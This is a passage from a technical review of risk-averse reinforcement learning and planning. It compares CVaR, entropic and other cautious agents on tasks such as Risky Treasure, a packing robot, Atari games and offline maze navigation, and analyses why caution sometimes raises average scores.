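Trinh and colleagues compared their CVaR searches, CATSO and PATSO, with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. They ran each program 50 times per task, with 10,000 to 100,000 simulations depending on the task, and played 200 evaluation games per run. The table gives the average number of disasters per 200 games. Two other searches based on mean returns did about as badly as the ordinary search shown here.

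| Task and τ | Disasters: ordinary | Disasters: CATSO | Disasters: PATSO | CVaR: ordinary | CVaR: CATSO | CVaR: PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure, 0.25 | 119.8 | 0 | 0 | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle, 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 |
| Risky Shortcut, 0.05 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | −14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Betting Game, 0.25 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 |
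| Guarded Maze, 0.25 | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Trinh and colleagues write that the ordinary searches "remain competitive on expected return", but their table does not include mean scores. The rules of some tasks allow an estimate of how much average score the cautious programs gave up.

The treasure game is the clearest case. The ordinary search failed in 120 of 200 games, about as often as a player who always goes for the treasure, so it averaged about 194 points. CATSO and PATSO took the sure 2 points every time, which eliminated all 120 failures but lowered the average by 192 points.

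In Risky Shortcut, the player can take a short route past a cliff or a longer, safe one. Each windy square on the short route has a 2% chance of blowing the player over the edge, for a loss of 20 points. Both cautious searches always avoided the cliff and scored 0 even in their worst games. Reaching the goal earns 5 points and each step loses 1, so no policy can average as much as 5. Caution therefore lowered their average score by less than 5 points.

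In Guarded Maze, the short path passes a guard who may add or subtract up to 60 points. The possible amounts are symmetric around zero, so if their probabilities are too, avoiding the guard lowers the average score only because the longer path takes more steps.

#### The navigation task

CATSO did not reduce disasters in Autonomous Vehicle, where the player crosses a road network and pays a random cost for each stretch. A lane always costs 4. The other roads have three possible costs with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4:

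| Road | Possible costs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 4 | 4.0 |
| Street | 2, 3, 5 | 3.4 |
| Main road | 3, 4, 7 | 4.8 |
| Highway | 1, 2, 10 | 4.8 |

A route of seven streets has a CVaR of about −31.1 at τ = 0.05, and a route of seven lanes always scores −28. These values are close to the measured results for ordinary search and PATSO, respectively. If ordinary search usually took the streets and PATSO usually took the lanes, PATSO's average score was about 4 points lower, at −28 instead of −23.8.

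A disaster in this task means incurring the largest cost on a high-risk road. Highways have a higher average cost than streets, so even a risk-neutral planner has little reason to use one, and the few disasters look more like search errors than deliberate risks. A run whose plan crossed a single highway would have about 80 disasters in its 200 games. That would raise the average number of disasters over 50 runs by 1.6, more than the gap of 0.6 between CATSO and ordinary search. The figures therefore show no clear benefit from CATSO, but they do not establish that it was more dangerous.

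PATSO chose the safer route, but CATSO's estimate of the starting position's value was closer to the nested CVaR target, with an error of 1.4 compared with PATSO's 5.1.

#### A safe option that both searches missed

Unlike the version used by Rigter and colleagues, this Betting Game has six rounds, and the player stakes a share of the current money in eighths, from none to all. Both cautious searches went bankrupt less often than ordinary search, but they still lost 5.6 and 13.7 points on average in their worst quarter of games. A player who staked nothing would score 0 in every game and so have a CVaR of 0, well above that of either program. The programs' remaining losses therefore came from poor planning, not from deliberately accepting a lower CVaR for a higher mean.

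Trinh and colleagues also tuned τ separately for each task and then measured CVaR at the chosen level. The results therefore cover only a favourable setting and do not show how play changes as caution rises. The CVaR figures also cannot be compared across tasks. The rival programs were all designed to maximise the mean, so the comparison does not show whether CATSO and PATSO are better than other cautious searches.

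### Entropic search and the packing robot

Santos and colleagues varied the caution parameter β in their entropic tree search. They used 5,000 simulations per search and 500 runs per setting, and rescaled costs so that each game's total lies between 0 and 1.

In the simplest task, a safe action leads to a state that costs 5 per step. A risky action usually leads to a state that costs 1 per step but sometimes to one that costs 20. The program's entropic cost was 0.170 at β = 0.01, which is very close to its mean cost, and 0.219 at β = 25. The safe action's total cost varies little, so its mean must be only slightly below 0.219, at about 0.21. Caution therefore raised the average cost by roughly a quarter. At β = 25 the program matched the exact solution, while a utility-based search adapted from Hayes and colleagues did worse, at 0.286.

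In a grid task, the player chooses between a route with one slippery square and a route with three. Each slippery square has a 1% chance of sending the player into a pit, so the second route has about a 3% risk, but its expected cost is lower. More cautious settings made the highest-cost outcomes less likely.

In the largest task, a simulated robot packs five grocery items into bags. The penalty is 10 for opening a bag, 50 for crushing a fragile item and 40 for spilling a liquid, plus a further penalty for any items the spill spoils. The number of possible situations grows so fast with the number of items that Santos and colleagues could not compute the exact solution for comparison.

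| Accidents in 500 games | β = 1 | β = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Crushed items | 17 | 1 |
| Spills | 23 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 7 |

The 90% confidence intervals for the totals are 30 to 50 and 3 to 11, so chance does not explain the drop. The utility-based search had almost the same totals, 40 and 5. The safer packing therefore comes from the entropic objective rather than from one particular search.

The paper gives no mean costs for this task, but the prices allow a rough check. Sixteen fewer crushed items and 17 fewer spills save 1,480 over 500 games, or about 3 per game, before counting spoiled items. A robot could avoid accidents by spreading the items over more bags, but if it opened more than about 0.3 extra bags per game, the bags would cost more than this saving. A user who wants few broken eggs might accept that, but the accident count alone is not enough to tell whether the average cost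 rose or fell.

### Detours and safer landings

In the cliff test of *Beyond Expectation*, which uses an exponential utility, the risk-averse agent averaged 17.0 steps over five training runs and the risk-neutral agent averaged 15.5. In the standard version of this game, the agent loses 1 point per step, so the risk-averse agent scored about 1.5 points lower. With so few runs, this difference is only about twice its standard error. The gap was larger for entropic Q-learning, a simpler learning method, which took 20.5 steps at the risk-averse setting and 15.5 at the risk-seeking one.

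The grid has no wind or other randomness, so an exact cautious planner would take the same shortest route as a risk-neutral one. But the learning agents choose their moves with some randomness, which makes walking along the edge dangerous, and their detours protect them from their own random missteps.

Three CVaR agents in the same test kept no consistent distance from the cliff, and their routes averaged 14.2, 14.5 and 16.7 steps. Two of them may have taken such short routes because a well-trained agent that rarely moves at random has little risk left to avoid here.

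When chance affects an agent's movement, different risk measures can lead to the same detour. In *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs*, Patton, Jeong and colleagues placed a zone of unpredictable movement between the start and the goal. The further an agent goes into the zone, the more its next position varies. The risk-neutral agents took the shortest path, through the zone, and their positions scattered widely. Agents using a variance penalty, entropic risk or CVaR all went around it and reached the goal by step 20.

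An agent can also avoid a large risk with almost no loss in average score. In the LunarLander test of Luo and colleagues, the noise on the right has a mean of zero, so the Gini agent could favour the left and lose little. The noise has a standard deviation of 90 points, nearly as much as the 100 points for a successful landing.

In two of their other tasks, a simulated robot earned reward by moving forward, and the randomness shrank as it did so. The policy with the best average reward was therefore also the safest. Only the Gini agent clearly tended to move forward. Because the agents with variance penalties didn't have to trade reward for safety, their failure to move forward was a learning problem.

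### How cautious agents play

Cautious agents in these tasks change their play in four main ways, and the price depends heavily on which of them the game allows.

| Behaviour | Example | Average score given up |
|---|---|---|
| Longer routes | Los Angeles drive, 20% level | 14 minutes on a 120-minute trip |
| Smaller stakes | Buying less stock, 20% level | 37 of 164 points |
| Early stopping | No bets after a jackpot, 20% level | 7 units compared with the lexicographic plan |
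| Refusal to play | Betting game, 2% level | 37 of 42 units |
| Refusal to play | Risky Treasure, τ = 0.25 | 192 of 194 points |

Taking a longer route usually loses few points because the player still reaches the goal and collects most of the reward. Betting less gives up part of the potential gain. Stopping early can lose points for no benefit when the player's lead is already large enough to absorb further losses, and the lexicographic method avoids much of this loss. Refusing to play gives up nearly all the available points when the gamble is the main source of them.

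The available actions therefore matter as much as the level of caution. A gambler who can stake one unit at a time, or a shop that can order slightly fewer items, can reduce risk gradually, but the player in the treasure game can only accept the whole gamble or refuse it.

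## Atari results and why cautious agents sometimes score more

An exact cautious planner can never average a higher score than an exact risk-neutral one. But in 2018, Dabney and colleagues trained cautious versions of their Atari agent, IQN, that averaged more points than the risk-neutral version in some games.

### The experiment on six games

Dabney and colleagues varied only the risk measure that IQN uses to choose actions. They tested the agents on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, and judged each one by its ordinary average score, whatever objective it had trained on.

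| Measure | Attitude to risk | Average score compared with risk-neutral IQN |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, τ = 0.1 | Averse | Much higher in Asterix and Assault, somewhat lower in Q\*bert and Space Invaders |
| A milder risk-averse measure | Averse | Much higher in Asterix and Assault |
| Prospect-theory curve, parameter 0.71 | Mixed | Almost the same |
| Wang, η = 1.5 | Seeking | The same or lower, and clearly lower in three games |

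The results appear as learning curves, which show the direction of each effect but not exact final scores. They surprised Dabney and colleagues, who had thought a risk-seeking agent might explore more. They called the reason for the cautious agents' gains an open question.

The researchers had already used the same six games to choose the network's design and the number of samples per update, but with the risk-neutral version, so this tuning probably didn't favour the cautious agents. Six games are a small sample, though, and they ran only the risk-neutral version in the full test on 57 games, so the experiment can't show how often caution helps across Atari.

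It is also unclear how much real risk the agents faced. The paper's main scores come from games that begin with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, and are otherwise deterministic. If the risk experiment used the same starts, most of the randomness after the start came from the agent's own exploratory moves. A cautious planner that calculated the odds exactly would have little risk to avoid in such a game.

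### Later Atari tests

There appear to be few direct follow-ups. Ávila Pires and colleagues tested their DηN agent on only one Atari game, Pong, and did not test it for caution. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) combines risk measures with different ways of discounting future rewards, but its Atari agent is risk-neutral, and the test compares two ways of handling discounting.

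None of these agents searches ahead during play. Trinh and colleagues tested cautious planners, but on five small tasks, none of them an Atari game. The 2018 gains are therefore evidence about learning agents, and a cautious tree search might not produce similar gains.

### What a higher average implies

A risk-neutral agent is trained to maximize its average score. If a cautious agent averages more, and the difference isn't due to lucky training runs, the risk-neutral agent fell short of the best possible average by at least that difference.

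With enough capacity, a risk-neutral network could represent the cautious agent's better policy. For each action, it would predict a single certain return equal to the cautious agent's CVaR for that action. The mean of a certain return is the return itself, so both networks would pick the same moves. The risk-neutral agent therefore either learned badly or learned to maximise something other than the reported score.

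Atari scores often differ widely between learning methods. DQN and QR-DQN both try to maximise the mean return, but on these same six games, DQN had an average human-normalised score of 253 over the last 10 million of 200 million training frames, while QR-DQN had 1,243, about five times as much. A risk measure could also raise scores by improving how the agent learns, for reasons that have little to do with risk.

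When the risk-neutral agent learns its task well, caution again lowers the average score but improves the worst outcomes. In a car task from *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), driving fast brings rare penalties. The risk-neutral agent learned to accelerate at full power, which gave it the highest mean return and the lowest CVaR. The paper's cautious agent kept its speed below the danger threshold and had the highest CVaR. Another agent also aimed for a high CVaR but preferred to drive fast, because it assumed that returns follow a bell curve and underestimated their spread at full power.

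### Staying alive

Dabney and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that caution may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns more points in many games.

Longer survival alone doesn't explain why a cautious agent would score more, because the mean return already includes every point a surviving player goes on to earn. A risk-neutral agent takes too many risks only if it undervalues survival, which discounting can cause. Suppose a player can earn 1 point per step for another 1,000 steps. Those steps add 1,000 points to the score, but their discounted value is only about 100 at γ = 0.99. A bold move now gains 20 points and has a 10% chance of ending the game. That chance lowers the expected score by 100 points but the discounted value by only about 10, so the agent makes the move even though it reduces the average score.

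The risk-neutral agent weighs a gain of 20 against an expected loss of 10 and makes the move. In the actual game score, the expected loss is 100, so the move lowers the average score by 80. An agent maximising CVaR at τ = 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, in which the move yields 20 and the game then ends. It compares this 20 with 100 for playing on and rejects the move.

Indirect evidence suggests that agents undervalue survival. When Clark and colleagues marked each lost life as the end of an episode in the training data, their risk-neutral agent's score in Q\*bert roughly tripled. But Q\*bert is one of the two games in which CVaR at τ = 0.1 lowered IQN's score. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the survival explanation could still be right, but the results suggest that guarding lives and maximising CVaR are not interchangeable.

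If the cautious agent scores more because it survives longer, it should play longer games while scoring at about the same rate as the other agent. A first check is to record the length of each game and the points per 1,000 frames. A stronger test would retrain both agents with unlimited lives and a fixed number of frames per game, which should remove most of the cautious agent's advantage if survival explains it.

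### Overestimated values

Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using the highest estimate among the next actions. When estimates contain errors, the highest one is often too high. Penalizing actions with uncertain estimates can correct for this.

Suppose an agent knows that a safe action is worth exactly 10. A risky action is worth 9, but the agent is equally likely to estimate its value as 12 or 6.

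| Estimate of the risky action | Choice without a penalty | True value | Estimate minus 2.5 | Choice with the penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Risky | 9 | 9.5 | Safe | 10 |
| 6 | Safe | 10 | 3.5 | Safe | 10 |

The agent averages 9.5 without the penalty and 10 with it, because the penalty makes it always take the safe action. The agent without the penalty also overestimates its score, because its higher estimate is 12 half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 11. Q-learning then passes this inflated value back to earlier positions.

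Something similar can happen inside IQN. The cautious version picks the next action by its risk measure but learns from that action's full return distribution. That action's mean return can't exceed the highest mean available, so with the same network, the cautious agent's learning target is never higher on average than the risk-neutral agent's.

Too large a penalty can lower the average score. If the risky action were worth 11, with the same error of 3 in either direction, its estimates would be 14 and 8. A penalty of 2.5 would then change neither choice, and the agent would average 10.5. With any penalty above 4, the agent would always choose the safe action and average 10, half a point less.

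The penalty in this example applies to estimation error, whereas IQN's risk measures penalise randomness in outcomes. Either can occur without the other. Suppose an action always scores 9, but the agent wrongly predicts a certain score of 12. The predicted distribution has no spread, so its CVaR is also 12, and a risk-averse agent still overestimates the action by 3.

Outcome randomness and estimation error tend to rise together when the agent has tried every action about equally often. If an action's returns have a standard deviation of 15, the average of 25 independent tries has a standard error of 3, the size of the error in the example. Subtracting one sixth of the standard deviation gives the penalty of 2.5. After 2,500 tries, the standard error is only 0.3, but the penalty is still 2.5. If this kind of error explains the Atari gains, the cautious agent's advantage should shrink with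 more training and may eventually reverse. Errors from the network don't necessarily shrink with more training.

The six-game experiment did not compare the agents' estimated returns with the returns they later collected. A researcher could do this by running each policy many times from the same positions. Another test would be to add Double DQN to both agents. Double DQN is a standard remedy for overestimation that uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value. IQN did not include it or the other improvements in Rainbow, a stronger risk-neutral agent. If overestimation is the cause, Double DQN should help the risk-neutral version more and narrow the gap.

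### Training on a different score

A risk-neutral agent may achieve its training objective and still score lower than a cautious one, because Atari agents usually train on clipped, discounted rewards. A small grid game from Moghimi and colleagues shows how this can favour caution. The agent commits to one of six goals. From nearest to farthest, their rewards are 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a sure 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30, with equal chances where there are two amounts.

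Moghimi and colleagues worked out the best goal under three levels of caution and two kinds of discounting. Exponential discounting is the usual kind, here with γ = 0.8. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward at step t by 1/(1 + t), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. The table shows each chosen goal's average payoff before discounting, calculated from Moghimi and colleagues' payoffs.

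| Discounting in training | Risk-neutral | Entropic, β = 0.5 | Entropic, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| Hyperbolic | 20 | 45 | 35 |

With hyperbolic discounting, the risk-neutral agent heads for the nearest goal. The cautious agents avoid that goal because it may pay nothing, and choose distant goals that happen to pay more on average. All of these plans are exact, so there are no learning errors. With exponential discounting, the cautious agents choose lower-paying goals. Atari agents normally discount exponentially, but the survival example above shows that caution can also help under exponential discounting.

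Reward clipping can also make a cautious agent score more. Suppose one move has a 0.5 probability of leading to three rewards of 10 points and otherwise leads to nothing, while another leads to a single sure reward of 50. Clipping counts each of these rewards as 1, so the moves are worth 1.5 and 1 on average. A risk-neutral agent therefore takes the first move and averages 15 real points, while an agent maximising CVaR at τ = 0.5 takes the second and gets 50.

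To test for a mismatch between the training objective and the game score, a researcher can report both the training return and the score for each agent. If the risk-neutral agent has the higher clipped, discounted return but the lower score, it did well on an objective that didn't match the score. If the cautious agent is ahead on both, the risk-neutral agent also had a learning problem. Retraining with unclipped rewards and a γ closer to 1 should show how much of the gap the mismatch caused.

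### Different experience

Caution also changes the data an agent learns from. An agent that avoids early deaths sees more of the later game, so its network trains more on that part.

Keramati and colleagues point out that the IQN experiments trained risk-averse and risk-seeking agents without addressing how to explore. They also cite Dilokthanakul and Shanahan (2018), who used risk-averse objectives to guide exploration. There is therefore a precedent for the idea that caution can lead to more useful experience, but the six-game results don't isolate this effect.

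Caution can also keep an agent from learning good strategies. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that this may happen when the agent trains on its lowest returns. In the same paper, an agent that simply chose actions by the CVaR of its learned return distributions had a noisy policy and did worse than a CVaR policy-gradient method. An agent that also trained with a cautious policy matched that method, so the effect of a risk measure depends on when the agent uses it.

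IQN uses its measure at three points: when it collects experience, when it forms learning targets and when it plays the test games. These can be set separately, because Q-learning can learn from moves that another policy chose. A researcher could make the agent cautious at only one point at a time:

| Cautious only when | A higher score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Collecting experience | More useful experience |
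| Forming learning targets | Less overestimation in the targets |
| Playing the test games | Correction of errors in the final estimates, or of a training return that undervalues survival |

The three effects may interact, so the experiment should also include agents that are cautious at two points and at all three.

### Caution with a fixed set of records

Offline agents learn only from recorded play, so caution cannot improve the data they learn from. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, October 2026) compared several ways of rating actions from a learned return distribution, keeping the rest of the agent the same. Simulated robots had to reach a goal in a maze, and the table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five training runs.

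| Rating rule | Maze with random teleports | Large maze, exploratory records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38 ± 7 | 84 ± 2 |
| CVaR | 54 ± 16 | 2 ± 1 |
| Entropic | 44 ± 16 | 86 ± 4 |
| Mean minus variance | 46 ± 8 | 85 ± 4 |
| Wang | 40 ± 10 | 86 ± 2 |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 71 ± 7 | 93 ± 3 |

On the teleport maze, CVaR raised the success rate from 38% to 54%, but the evidence for this gain is weak. If the reported ranges are standard deviations across runs, the difference is only about twice its standard error. Kang and Kwon also chose the CVaR level separately for each task and reported the best result. In the large maze, even the best CVaR setting almost always failed.

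Kang and Kwon's own rule did better in both mazes. It multiplies the probability of each possible return by (1 − C)^δ, where C is the probability of that return or a lower one, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. When there are many closely spaced returns, this is the power measure that Dabney and colleagues described in 2018, with η = −δ. With the default δ = 2, an action's rating is the expected lowest return from three plays. For the teleport maze, Kang and Kwon used δ = 7, which gives the expected lowest return from eight plays.

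More caution did not always help. In the large maze, the success rate rose and then collapsed:

| δ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, % | 82 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 65 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the tasks have deterministic dynamics, so chance in the game explains little of the spread in returns. Kang and Kwon attribute most of it to the records, which mix good and bad play. The same move can lead to success in one record and failure in another because the recorded players acted differently afterwards. Penalising the spread steers the agent towards moves with consistently good results, but it can make the agent reject a good move that weak players failed to follow up.

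Kang and Kwon argue that reducing this spread directly raises success, but their CVaR results do not fit that account. CVaR increased the variance of the learned returns by 8% in the teleport maze, where success rose, and reduced it by 13% in the large maze, where success fell to 2%.

The agents also trained on a discounted penalty of 1 per step until they reached the goal, but the tables report successes. A slower, more reliable route can raise the success rate without improving the training return. The study therefore shows that caution can help without changing the agent's experience, but not whether it helped by correcting learning errors or by compensating for the mismatch between training return and success rate.

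### Steadier training in a game of tag

When several agents learn at once, each one's best move keeps changing as the others learn, and training may never settle. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, use risk aversion to make training steadier. Each player plans as if an adversary could shift the other players' choices against it. The adversary is penalized for moving away from those players' actual policies, and the penalty is smaller when the planning player is more risk-averse. With enough risk aversion, a player's best policy hardly depends on what the others are doing, so changes in their play disturb its training less.

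In the tag experiment, two pursuers learned to catch a runner whose policy stayed fixed. Across five training runs per method, the cautious version had more consistent learning curves than the risk-neutral version and a similar final reward. Zhang and Mazumdar also compared it with two established algorithms for training several agents:

| Method | Final reward, mean ± standard deviation across runs |
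|---|---|
| Cautious agents | 36.7 ± 2.7 |
| MAPPO | 35.5 ± 4.9 |
| MADDPG | 30.2 ± 9.5 |

The cautious agents' lead over MAPPO is about half its standard error, so the experiment is better evidence that they train more steadily than that they score higher on average. The spread in scores is between training runs, not between games.

This kind of caution is about the other players' choices, not dice or other chance events. Each of the six Atari games had only one learning agent, so conflict between learners cannot explain the gains in Asterix and Assault.
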